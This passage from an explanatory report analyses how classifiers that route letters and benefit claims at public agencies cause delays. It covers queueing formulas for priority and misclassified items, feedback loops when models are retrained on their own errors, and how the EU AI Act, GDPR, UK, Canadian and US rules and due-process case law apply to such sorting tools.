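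A misrouted letter can sit at an agency without causing anyone there trouble, whereas a software fault usually keeps causing trouble until someone fixes it. If nobody at the agency redirects mail, r is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay. This is roughly what happened to the medical letters that doctors wrongly sent to Capita, which had no duty to forward them. The National Audit Office later described a backlog of 374,000 items.

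NHS Shared Business Services had a duty to redirect letters, but it could not have worked out its average delay. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it estimated that it redirected about 700,000 items a year, but it did not record how many it received or what they were.

### Twenty times as long in the ordinary queue

An urgent letter can also reach the right team without an urgent flag. Its extra wait then depends mainly on how busy the team is. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out waiting times for priority queues, using urgent messages on a crowded communication channel as an example. The derivation here follows Virtamo's lecture notes, *Priority queues*.

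Suppose one caseworker takes items flagged as urgent first, but finishes the current item before starting another. Let the load ρ be the share of time the caseworker is busy, and let ρ₁ be the part of that load from flagged items. Let R be the average time left on the current item when a new one arrives.

A flagged item waits for the item in hand and for the flagged items ahead of it. The work in those items averages ρ₁ times the flagged wait, because a longer wait means a longer line. So the flagged wait, W₁, satisfies

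W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which gives W₁ = R ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

An unflagged item waits for all of that too. It also waits for the unflagged items ahead of it and for every flagged item that arrives in the meantime. These add ρ times its own wait, W₂:

W₂ = W₁ + ρW₂, which gives W₂ = W₁ ÷ (1 − ρ)

An unflagged item therefore waits 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as long as a flagged one, which is five times as long at 80% load and 20 times at 95%. An urgent letter that the classifier misses is unflagged, so at 95% load it waits 20 times as long as it should.

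The result holds for a caseworker who gets items at random but at a steady average rate, takes them in order of arrival within each group, and has enough time to handle them all eventually. Lecture notes from Technion, an Israeli university, give a formula for several caseworkers sharing the queues, and the ratio is the same if handling times vary randomly around the same average for both groups. Real agencies have busy seasons and staff holidays, so 20 is only a rough guide. If the load reaches 100%, the ordinary queue grows without limit, though flagged items may still be handled quickly.

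The ratio can also make a classifier look more harmful than it is. Suppose each case takes exactly one working day, the load is 95%, and the classifier flags 5% of cases. A flagged case waits half a day and a missed one waits ten days. But without flags, everyone would have waited 9.5 days, so the missed person waits only half a day longer. This supports DWP's argument that its letter scanner leaves hardly anyone worse off, at least while it flags few letters.

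### How false flags slow both queues

The argument weakens as the number of flags grows. Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied software that moves suspicious medical scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. Their *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) gives a formula that works equally well for letters:

average wait of urgent cases = recall × W₁ + (1 − recall) × W₂

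The next table applies it to the caseworker with a 95% load. The rows for 5% and 12% use the two thresholds from the opening example of 1,000 letters. The recall figures for 50% and 80% are guesses. All waits are in working days.

| Share of cases flagged | Recall | Wait if flagged | Wait if missed | Average for urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.9 |
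| 12% | 90% | 0.5 | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 98% | 0.9 | 18.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 99.5% | 2.0 | 39.6 | 2.2 |
| All | 100% | 9.5 | n/a | 9.5 |

Flagging 12% of cases as urgent instead of 5% is clearly worthwhile. Raising the share from 12% to 50% slightly reduces the average wait for urgent cases, but the few that the classifier still misses wait 18 days instead of 11. Above 50%, false flags slow the urgent queue so much that the average wait for urgent cases rises, and flagging every case helps no more than flagging none.

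A flag shortens one person's wait by lengthening other people's. A theorem by Leonard Kleinrock, included in Virtamo's notes, implies that the average wait across everyone stays the same whatever order the caseworker chooses, if all cases take equally long on average.

This is often a good trade. In one of the FDA team's examples, a single radiologist working at 80% load spent ten minutes on each scan, and one patient in ten had the disease. Software with a recall of 95% and a false-flag rate of 12% got the scans of patients with the disease read about 36 minutes sooner on average. The team assumed that the radiologist stops reading a routine scan as soon as a flagged one arrives, which few caseworkers would do with a half-finished claim.

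But the patients who wait longer may also be in danger. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, modelled software that checks scans for strokes caused by a blocked artery, in a queue that also included patients with bleeding around the brain. The stroke patients saved the most time when the software wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it checked, and the patients with bleeding then waited less than 15 minutes longer. With more false flags, the stroke patients saved less time and the delay for patients with bleeding grew to about 50 minutes. Similarly, a claimant whose problem falls outside the eight categories of DWP's scanner waits behind everyone it flags, however well it works.

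Agencies can reduce this harm without a better classifier. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) studied human moderators who review online posts in an order based on predicted labels. Their rule uses the classifier's known error rates to estimate how many posts of each real type are under each label, rather than treating every label as true, and it gives more weight to items as they age. With a similar rule, an agency could handle an old letter without a flag before a new one with a flag, because the old letter may have been urgent all along. Lee and colleagues also found that a more accurate classifier need not reduce the total harm from waiting.

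Their rule is hard to apply in practice because an agency must know how often its classifier misses each type of letter, and few agencies do. *Priority Assignment in Waiting-Line Problems Under Conditions of Misclassification* proposes a simpler idea, a "mixed" group for items that nobody can classify with confidence. A letter that might mention hunger or only concern a grocery receipt could go in a middle queue instead of the slowest one.

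Ranking rules can cause delays even when the labels are right. Limited staffing at VBA helped to delay the old herbicide-related claims, but VA OIG (2024) found that the ranking rules did too. Some rules gave extra priority to particular herbicide claims, which then overtook much older ones that the rules did not cover. On 1 August 2022, the system sent out 1,071 herbicide-related claims for decision, of which only 180 were at least a year old. It held back 10,448 others that were at least a year old, including one that was 566 days old. A separate rule gave the same age score to every claim between 126 and 364 days old, so a few extra points for something else could put a four-month-old claim ahead of one that had waited nearly a year.

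### People who write again and people who give up

Someone who hears nothing will often write again or phone. Managers call this "failure demand", meaning contact that an organisation could have avoided by getting things right earlier. HMRC, Britain's tax authority, estimated that 72% of the calls it received in 2023–24 were failure demand, according to the National Audit Office's *Customer service* (2024). Misrouted letters can account for only some of these calls, since people also phone about late refunds and confusing forms.

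The extra contacts compete with first-time ones for the same staff. If each contact leads on average to c further contacts, which in turn lead to others, then:

total contacts = first contacts ÷ (1 − c)

If the caseworker who spends a day on each case has a 90% load from first contacts alone, the average wait without priorities is 4.5 days. If 5% of contacts lead to a repeat that takes as long to handle as the original, the load rises to 94.7% and the average wait doubles to nine days. At 10%, the load reaches 100% and the queue never stops growing. Longer waits also make people more likely to write again, so the share of contacts that lead to a repeat tends to rise when staff have the least spare time. Repeats probably take less time than this if staff recognise them quickly, but staff can't compare a repeat with the first letter if the agency has lost it.

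In 2022–23 people spent a total of 798 years waiting to speak to an HMRC adviser, up from 365 years in 2019–20, and the average call took 21% longer to handle. Tax Adviser's *HMRC need to break vicious cycle of ‘failure demand’* (2025) links the problem to the need for investment in customer service, which is expensive at first but should recover some of its cost if people no longer have to call twice.

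Sending a second letter sometimes works, because it may reach the right team even if the first didn't. If each letter independently has a 2% chance of going astray, both will go astray in only one case in 2,500. The odds are much worse for someone whose handwriting the software can't read, since her second letter will probably fail for the same reason as the first. Duplicates can also end up with different teams, which may send conflicting replies or each assume that the other is handling the case.

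Other people never write again. The best evidence on who gives up comes from Indiana, where IBM took over the processing of welfare applications in two thirds of counties. Online and telephone services replaced meetings with local caseworkers. According to Wu's *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being*, the new obstacles included a zero-tolerance policy on errors, demands to resubmit every eligibility document, and long waits at call centres.

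*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) compared counties using records of nearly three million recipients. One year after automation, enrolment had fallen by 15% in food assistance, 24% in cash assistance for poor families and 4% in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The study measures the effect of automation as a whole, so it can't show how much of the decline came from documents going missing. But having to resend everything and then wait on the phone is much like what happens to someone whose letter an agency has misfiled.

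Wu told a conference that among people already receiving benefits, the needier tended to lose them, while the applicants who failed to get in were less needy. Losing someone's renewal form may therefore do more harm than losing a first application. The fall in Medicaid enrolment largely persisted after the state abandoned IBM's system.

When people give up, they send fewer repeat letters, the queue gets shorter, and the average reply gets faster. An agency that watches only its workload could wrongly conclude that its service has improved.

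### When the archive counts a mistake as correct

When an agency trains a classifier on archived mail, as staff at HMRC proposed to do, the training data includes letters that the wrong team closed. If an earlier classifier chose those teams, its uncorrected mistakes become training data for the next version.

Let b be the error rate the classifier would have if all its training labels were correct. Let c now stand for the share of its mistakes that nobody corrects. If the agency retrains it only on mail that the previous version sorted, and each wrong label leads to one more mistake of the same kind, then:

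next error rate = b + c × current error rate

As with the British visa refusals, the rate eventually settles, here at b ÷ (1 − c). Suppose b is 2%. If staff redirect half of the misrouted letters and close the rest, the rate settles at 4%. If they redirect only one in ten, the rate rises to 3.8% after the first retraining and 5.4% after the second, and eventually settles at 20%.

The agency might not notice how often its classifier misroutes cases, because its records count only the errors that staff corrected. If a classifier misroutes 4% of cases and staff correct half of those errors, the records show a 2% error rate. They would show the same rate for a classifier that misroutes 20% of cases if staff correct only a tenth of its errors.

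Actual models don't follow the formula exactly. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) tested repeated retraining on pictures, starting with 50,000 and adding 5,000 each round, and measured the share the model labelled as dogs. The bias stayed fairly stable because the model roughly reproduced the proportions in its training data instead of exaggerating them. The bias grew more when the researchers kept the training set from growing, so that the model's errors did not shrink over time. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024) lists studies of such amplification in fields including resource allocation and clinical trials.

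Retraining a classifier that always picks the most common answer can remove scattered mistakes but make a consistent one permanent. Suppose 40% of letters from foster carers have gone to the wrong team, which answered them as best it could. The model may learn to send all such letters to the right team, since most of them went there. If the figure was 60%, it may send them all to the wrong team, and within a year or two the archive will contain hardly any examples of correct routing.

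### What stops an error from growing

The most direct remedy is for someone to read the letter again before the agency closes the case. In the four-step example, a final reader who caught 80% of the mistakes would cut the error rate from 7.8% to 1.6%. That reader should see the letter before the label and have access to any records that earlier staff lacked. Otherwise the second reading will tend to reach the same conclusion as the first, as it did at VBA.

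Redirecting misrouted cases quickly is cheaper than improving the classifier and may help more. In the earlier example, raising first-time accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the number of people affected, but each of them still loses 33 days. Cutting the time in each wrong queue from 30 days to three affects the same number of people but reduces each person's loss to about three days. Redirection also adds a correct label to the archive for future training, provided that staff record the new destination as a correction.

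Staff need a reason to do it, however. VBA measures its claims assistants partly by work credits, which they enter themselves for each task. Of the 15 whom VA OIG interviewed, five took no credit for handling unidentified mail and a sixth was unsure which credit to take. An employee who gets no credit for spending twenty minutes working out where a letter belongs may reasonably decide to spend that time on work that earns credit.

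The third remedy is to count waiting time from the day the agency first received the letter. Suppose a letter spends 30 days in each of two wrong queues and 15 in the right one. If the count restarts at every transfer, all three teams meet a 30-day target, while the sender waits 75 days. Counting from receipt shows the full 75 days, and the agency can use that figure to move the letter up the queue. When staff find that an application repeats an earlier one, they should give it the first application's receipt date. This would have spared the veteran with prostate cancer his loss.

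VBA has made its national queue more sensitive to the age of claims. In September 2022 it began ranking claims for the specialised teams more closely by age, and in March 2023 it added age rules at 156, 216, 271 and 321 days. It also corrected an error that had made every claim look one day younger than it was, which could keep a claim just below the age for a higher score.

None of this helps when someone has wrongly closed a letter, because the agency stops timing a letter once it is closed. VBA changed its manual in June 2026 so that mail it certifies as unidentifiable stays visible in its system indefinitely, which at least lets an employee find a lost claim later. But when VA OIG checked more packets that June and July, it found no significant change from the mistakes in its original sample. VBA has promised better access to records, quality reviews of this mail and mandatory training,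 with the last of its changes due in July 2027.

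## Which laws on automated systems cover sorting

VBA made its changes after an audit. Laws on automated systems could also require an agency to look for its sorting errors, but most of them apply only to software that makes or strongly influences decisions about people. Whether they cover a sorting tool depends on the country and on what the tool does with a letter.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its strictest duties, short of a ban, apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III gives an exhaustive list of high-risk uses in eight areas. One entry covers AI that public authorities, or firms acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider, usually the developer, must manage the system's risks, build in logging and state how accurate it is. The authority must tell people when it uses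 the system to help make decisions about them.

According to the European Commission's web page *AI Act*, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system took a particular action, so it may be hard to tell whether someone applying for a benefit was unfairly disadvantaged. A person whose claim went to the wrong queue has the same problem and may not know that software was involved.

### Four exemptions and a bar on profiling

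A sorting tool can avoid high-risk status by falling outside every use in Annex III. If it falls within one, its provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3) by showing that the system is intended to do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
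- prepare for an assessment

Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists a system that "classifies incoming documents into categories" as one example of a narrow procedural task. Read alone, the recital would seem to exempt most software that sorts mail.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) take a narrower view. A program that sorts school applications by the grade each child is applying for is exempt, because it only uses what is on the form. It loses this exemption if it scores or ranks the applications, or labels some of the material "less useful", because that involves judging what matters to the decision. The second and third exemptions are little use to a mailroom, since they cover software that checks work a person has finished. The fourth covers tasks such as indexing and searching, provided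 they have very little effect on the assessment that follows.

The conditions for exemption share the idea that an exempt system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. A provider whose system meets one of them does not have to show separately that it is safe, because the Commission deems the system not to pose a significant risk, even though some risks may remain. Under the draft, adding a human to the process is not enough by itself to get an exemption, though DWP and the Home Office both defend their sorting by pointing out that staff make the decisions.

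A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or behaviour. Predicting from applicants' age and address who will stay unemployed would be profiling, but grouping them by age is not necessarily profiling.

### Fixed folders and ranked claims

The table shows how the Commission would treat several kinds of sorting.

| What the software does | Status in the draft | Reason |
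|---|---|---|
| Files visa documents in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates | Can be exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Finds incomplete forms so that staff can return them | Can be exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Advises which office or official should assess a benefit claim | Outside Annex III | Does not evaluate eligibility |
| Assesses claims for income support and puts them in order | High-risk | Affects when people get benefits, and whether they get them |
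| Flags benefit claims for investigation | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal |
| Assesses healthcare applications to see which need in-depth examination by an outside body | High-risk | Decisive step towards getting care |

The Commission is right to count timing as an influence on benefits, because delay is the most common harm from bad sorting. But it counts delay only when the software has assessed the claim or the claimant, so software that delays a claim by sending it to the wrong office is not classed as high-risk.

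The third and last rows also describe similar software. Both kinds send an application to someone else, but only one assesses the merits of the application to choose the destination. A tool that sends "complicated" claims to specialists could belong in either row, depending on what counts as complicated.

Britain's visa sorter, CARS, shows another gap in the EU's AI Act. If a similar system in the EU matched applicants to risk profiles, it would probably count as profiling and would be hard to describe as a narrow procedural task. But the Act covers only software that infers how to produce its output, which probably excludes systems that follow rules written entirely by officials, even though a fixed rule could delay an applicant as long as a trained model could.

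Providers can't avoid the law by splitting a system into parts. If one program reads claims, another labels them and a third orders the queue, the Commission would judge them together, as long as their joint output materially influences individual decisions. The same rule applies to AI agents that pass work to each other. Irish Revenue's routing model is harmless enough by itself, but a chain of agents that routed benefit claims, assessed them and closed the weak ones would be high-risk as a whole.

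### Tax is not a benefit

Revenue's query sorter is subject to the AI Act because Ireland is in the EU, but it is almost certainly not high-risk. It only chooses a department, and its users mostly ask about tax. The Commission excludes tax remission from the benefits category because remission is "not a service or benefit as such", even when it supports people financially.

This makes the law easier to apply, but the line is somewhat arbitrary. A European government could give a family €800 as a child benefit or as a tax reduction, and software that assessed the claim would be high-risk only if the money were a benefit. Tax credits paid out in cash are a less clear case, because they resemble the family benefits that the draft covers. The Commission's paragraph on tax remission doesn't mention them.

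### A claim sent to the wrong office

Suppose a cleaner in an EU country applies for sickness benefit. Software mistakes her claim for a pension enquiry and sends it to the pensions office, which takes 33 days to forward it. In a neighbouring region, different software correctly identifies another cleaner's sickness benefit claim but wrongly judges that he is unlikely to qualify and puts him at the back of the queue, so he also waits an extra 33 days.

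| | Her claim | His claim |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistake | Wrong office | Eligibility score too low |
| Extra wait | 33 days | 33 days |
| High-risk under the draft? | No | Yes |
| Must the provider meet the Act's accuracy and logging rules? | No | Yes |
| Must the agency tell the claimant about the AI? | No | Yes |

The treatment differs because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This is a reasonable way to write product rules, because a provider has to know its duties before anyone uses the product. But losing claims is not a router's intended purpose, so the harm from losing them through silent misclassification doesn't affect how the Act classifies the router.

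If the agency used the labels from a program sold for labelling documents to decide which claims to close, it would be changing the program's intended purpose. The European Commission explains in the opening chapter of the draft that the system could then become high-risk and the agency could take on the provider's duties.

Canada put its model for closing recalculations in the lowest of four risk levels. A similar model in the EU would probably be high-risk from the start, because the Commission interprets evaluating eligibility to include the amount of a benefit and checks after payment that may show someone got too little.

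### Would DWP's letter scanner be high-risk?

The AI Act doesn't govern DWP, but the department's Vulnerability Scanner is a good test of where the Commission draws the line in its draft. The scanner does not assess anyone's eligibility. The nearest example in the draft is software that identifies people who need preventive care. That software is outside Annex III as long as nobody uses its results to "prioritise, exclude or otherwise influence access" to the service.

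DWP uses the scanner to prioritise letters, and people whose letters it flags can get help within a day, including from specialist staff. The Commission treats software that allocates limited hours of home care as high-risk, and DWP's specialists presumably have limited time too. But home-care software decides how much of a service people get, while the scanner mostly decides whose letter staff read first. DWP could argue that everyone keeps the same right to the same benefit. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

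If the scanner did fall within Annex III, it would have no exemption, because it almost certainly profiles people. It evaluates a writer's health and finances when it concludes from her letter that she is suicidal or has no money. The redacted text probably still counts as personal data, because staff can trace the writer through the letter's document number.

Annex III has a separate entry for AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls. Such software doesn't decide anyone's benefits, so the legislators evidently accepted that putting people in the wrong order can be dangerous enough by itself. The entry presumably doesn't cover a letter to a benefits office, even if the writer says she plans to kill herself.

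### The draft, the register and the new dates

The guidelines are still a draft. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The Commission had apparently not adopted one by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy still expects regulators to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good reasons.

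The provider decides whether its system qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. A regulator can ask for the reasoning, overrule the decision, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, kept the duty to register exempt systems but shortened the entries. It removed the requirements to summarise why the provider considers the system not to be high-risk and to list the countries where it is available. An entry will still include the system's name, its purpose and the exemption claimed. A journalist or charity could therefore learn that a provider calls its claims sorter a "narrow procedural task", but not why, as only the authorities have access to the full reasoning.

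A system outside Annex III does not have to appear in the database, so the cleaner would find no entry for the software that sent her claim to the pensions office.

The amending regulation also postponed the rules for systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that starts using a system to rank benefit claims in November 2027 could therefore do so for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules apply.

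### When a score counts as a decision

Falling outside the AI Act's high-risk category does not free an agency from data protection law, which the Act leaves in force. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions hold:

1. There is a decision.
2. It is based solely on automated processing, including profiling.
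3. It has legal effects on the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Such automated decisions are forbidden unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Agencies have usually assumed that sorting does not count as a decision. Britain's data protection regulator reasoned this way when it automated its replies to change-of-address emails.

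The Court of Justice weakened this assumption in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal the factors or their weights, and argued that any decision was the lender's.

The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the refusal had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

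### Is a routing label a decision?

The reasoning in SCHUFA fits sorting quite well. A label, like a score, comes before the official decision and can largely determine what happens next. If staff who receive a letter marked "no action needed" almost always close it, they draw strongly on the label. Sorting also leaves the same gap in protection, because the person who closed the letter can't explain how the software chose the label, and the team that runs the software can say it decided nothing. The sender is arguably worse off than the woman in Germany, who at least knew that a lender had refused her.

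The effect can also be serious enough. For someone with no savings, a month without income is at least as significant as a refused loan.

But there are good arguments against extending the ruling this far. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person and determined whether she got a loan, whereas a routing label usually describes a letter and determines who will deal with it. Most wrong labels delay a letter by a few days, which is hardly "similarly significant" to a legal effect. It is also odd to call a mistake that nobody notices a decision. If a clerk dropped a claim behind a cabinet, we would say that the agency had lost it rather than decided against it.

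A broad reading would also be awkward because Article 22 forbids these decisions unless an exception applies. An agency might need a specific law before it could use software to route its mail, and even a spam filter could be unlawful if it might hide a letter with a deadline.

The best answer probably depends on what the software's output does:

- If the software names a team and someone there reads the letter, Article 22 is unlikely to apply, because the reader can still send it elsewhere.
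- If it ranks claims so that some wait for months, the case is stronger, particularly when the ranking rests on a prediction about the claimant.
- If it closes claims that nobody then reads, the agency has in effect refused to consider them, and it is hard to see why the lack of a refusal letter should put this outside Article 22.

Courts would also need a way to tell whether staff draw strongly on a label. The obvious measure is how often they leave it unchanged, but this depends on the software's accuracy as well as on their own care. Suppose staff accept every correct label and fix half of the wrong ones:

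share left unchanged = accuracy + ½ × (1 − accuracy)

If staff correct half of the software's wrong labels and leave the right ones alone, they will leave 99% of labels unchanged when the software is 98% accurate and 80% when it is 60% accurate. The staff are equally careful in both cases, but those with the better software look as if they accept its labels without checking. The share of wrong labels that staff correct is a more useful measure than the share of all labels they leave unchanged. An agency can find it only by having someone check labels that staff accepted.

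### Britain's new test

UK courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. Parliament has also replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. Organisations can now use software alone to make most significant decisions, as long as they tell the people affected, let them comment, and let them get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for significant decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health information.

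The Act defines human involvement but not what counts as a decision, so it is still disputed whether sorting a letter is one. DWP can point out that people assess every letter its scanner flags and decide every award. But no one is involved when the scanner fails to flag a letter, and a caseworker may not read that letter until weeks later. If leaving a letter off the daily list is a decision, it is a solely automated one. It is also based partly on health data, because the software has to process what people write about their health to classify a letter as not urgent.

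The Act lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and what counts as a similarly significant effect, so they could settle the question. For example, they could state that a person who has seen only the label was not meaningfully involved.

Britain's public register of algorithmic tools covers sorting better than British data protection law does. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the Foreign Office have both published records for tools that they say make no decisions. But a record only describes a tool, and the DWP's can leave out how many letters the scanner misses.

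### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers technology that assists or replaces officials' judgment, but only where there is an administrative decision to make. Departments have to judge how close a sorting tool is to such a decision. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada considers that tools need no impact assessment if they neither make nor recommend a decision, so it exempts those that only assign files to officers. By this reasoning, its email sorter would not need an assessment either.

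The Canadian rules cover some sorting that is tied to a particular claim or application, as the assessment of the employment insurance model shows. They are less likely to cover the sorting of a general inbox, where a document that someone needs for an application can be misrouted before anyone links the two.

In the United States, the main guidance on AI for federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to put safeguards in place for these uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal.

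The "principal basis" test is hard for a sorting tool to meet. An IRS employee who rejects a taxpayer's request relies on the tax return and the law, not on the queue it came from. The IRS could therefore conclude that its planned routing tool is not high-impact, even though a taxpayer can lose her chance to object if her letter goes to the wrong queue. The word "actions" gives some support to the opposite view. If the IRS sends a collection notice because software misfiled a reply, the notice is an action, and the filing error is a principal reason for it. But an agency will usually classify a tool by its purpose, as in Europe.

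The US inventory of AI uses covers more than high-impact ones, so it should list a routing tool even if the tool isn't classed as high-impact. However, the IRS's entries show how incomplete the inventory can be.

### The case for light rules

Regulators have good reasons to leave most sorting software alone. When a letter goes to the wrong team, someone there usually forwards it. If every tool that labels documents were classed as high-risk, regulators would have thousands of folder systems to supervise and less time for software that predicts fraud. EU legislators had already found the burden of the AI Act heavier than expected, and they cut the registration entries to make them more proportionate to the risk.

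Strict rules could also make services worse. These laws do not require clerks who sort letters by hand to measure their accuracy, although clerks can make many mistakes, as VBA's staff did. If the duty applies only to software, a cautious agency may keep its clerks and never find out how many letters they lose. A department that adds a search for suicidal writers to its mail software might also take on duties that it would avoid if the software only labelled topics. If such duties had discouraged DWP from building its scanner, they would probably have done more harm than the scanner's mistakes.

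The objection is that light rules are justified only if errors are small or easy to notice, and a letter that nobody forwards is a serious error for the sender and hard to notice. Under the Commission's draft, the provider of a tool that only routes claims doesn't have to count the tool's errors or even register it. The agency then has no evidence of harm, so the light rules look justified.

Legislators could largely address both concerns by basing the rules on what happens to an item after the software sorts it. They could regulate a tool lightly if a person reads every item before the agency closes it and no item can stay at the back of the queue indefinitely. Software that closes items unread would count as making decisions, whatever its provider calls it. Irish Revenue's router would stay lightly regulated under this rule, while Canada's recalculation model would not. The rule would be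 hard to enforce because an agency can claim that staff read everything, and an inspector would have to check how many seconds they spend on each letter.

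## What a person can do when a letter has been misrouted

Where the laws on automated systems don't cover a sorting tool, the sender has to rely on the ordinary ways of challenging an agency, and most of those begin with a decision. The agency decides a claim and sends a notice that gives reasons, explains how to appeal and starts the time limit for appealing. If the claim goes to the wrong team, nobody decides it or sends a notice, so a tribunal that reviews decisions would have nothing to review. Meanwhile, other time limits can keep running, such as the one for objecting to an earlier decision that the misrouted letter was meant to dispute.

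Until recently, under the "implicit denial" rule, the VA's decision on one claim could count as a refusal of a related claim that it never mentioned. A federal appeals court ruled in February 2026 that a 2017 law on notices had abolished this rule, according to *Federal Court Rules that the Department of Veterans Affairs Must Provide Veterans* (2026), a press release from the legal charity NVLSP. A veteran whose second claim got lost can now argue that it is still open, but she first has to find out that nobody is working on it.

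### Does a wrong label take away property?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without "due process of law". In the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New Yorkers on welfare complained that officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. The court held that people who qualify for welfare are legally entitled to it, so officials must give them notice with reasons, and a hearing, before stopping it. Someone wrongly cut off could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to search for food would make it harder to challenge the welfare office.

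The court was less demanding about disability benefits in 1976. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it weighed three things:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- what the safeguard would cost the government

In Mathews v. Eldridge, the US Supreme Court decided that a full hearing could wait until after disability payments stopped. Recipients could see the evidence and reply in writing beforehand, and anyone who later won received all the payments they had missed.

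Someone whose benefit claim has gone to the wrong office has a decent case under these factors for at least an acknowledgement. She may lose a month's income, and an acknowledgement might reveal the mistake and would cost little to send. But a court weighs the factors only if the government has deprived her of something, which is harder to show.

The Supreme Court has never settled whether people applying for a benefit have the same protection as those already receiving it, although lower federal courts have generally said that they do. An applicant would also have to show that a delay amounts to a deprivation. Bernard Schroeder, an injured Chicago firefighter, waited eight months for disability benefits while two officials withheld a medical certificate. In *Schroeder v. City of Chicago*, Posner (1991) ruled against him because Illinois law set no deadline for paying and the pension board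 had backdated the money. Posner accepted that a delay must become a deprivation at some point, and cited one case in which judges found 19 months unremarkable and another in which nearly four years was too long. The Seventh Circuit had likewise held in *Wright v. Califano* (1978) that long waits for Social Security hearings were undesirable but constitutional.

A legal deadline helps a person whose letter has been misrouted. *The Constitutional Right to Timely Processing of Welfare Applications*, a law review note, argues that an American welfare programme required to pay with "reasonable promptness" deprived applicants of property when it processed their applications slowly.

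Negligence is another difficulty, because the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official's negligence does not deprive anyone of property in the constitutional sense. That rule probably covers a clerk who misfiles one letter. If an agency knowingly runs a classifier that loses 2% of claims, a claimant could challenge the procedure instead of the individual mistake, but this argument is largely untested for sorting software.

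A person whose letter was misrouted has a much better case if the mistake makes her claim lapse. In *Logan v. Zimmerman Brush Co.* (1982), an Illinois agency had accidentally scheduled a meeting about a worker's discrimination complaint five days after the legal time limit, and the state's courts held that his complaint had expired. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the right to use the complaints procedure was property, and that the state could not destroy it through its own error. A federal appeals court later found a violation when New York processed applications for heating aid slowly but enforced a rigid cut-off date, according to PastPaperHero's summary of *Kapps v. Wing*.

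An Arizona court applied this reasoning to appeals that a state agency had failed to pass on. Starting in 2013, an employee of the state's benefits department hid about 350 people's appeals in her workspace instead of sending them to court. The department reportedly noticed only in late 2016. About 200 of the appeals reached the court at least a year late, and roughly a third of those were three to four years late. Judge Peter Swann and his colleagues held that the delay had violated due process in all six cases before them, but all six people lost their appeals on the merits.

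The remedy was modest. The department had to waive the interest that its delay had added to benefits three of the six had to repay. It also had to send future appeals to the court within 30 days, report on them monthly, and stop deleting relevant records. The judges relied heavily on the employee's bad faith and the department's failure to notice for years, so an agency that regularly checked its classifier for errors would probably get more sympathy.

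### Suing over silence

Many countries let people go to court when an authority has not made a decision. In Germany, a claimant can sue if the authority has taken unreasonably long to decide without sufficient reason. Otherwise, according to a legal paper published by the Bundestag, an authority could keep people out of court by doing nothing. The claimant must normally wait three months before suing, or less in special circumstances. For most social benefits, a separate law makes the wait six months. If the authority has a good reason for the delay, the court pauses the case and sets a deadline for the decision.

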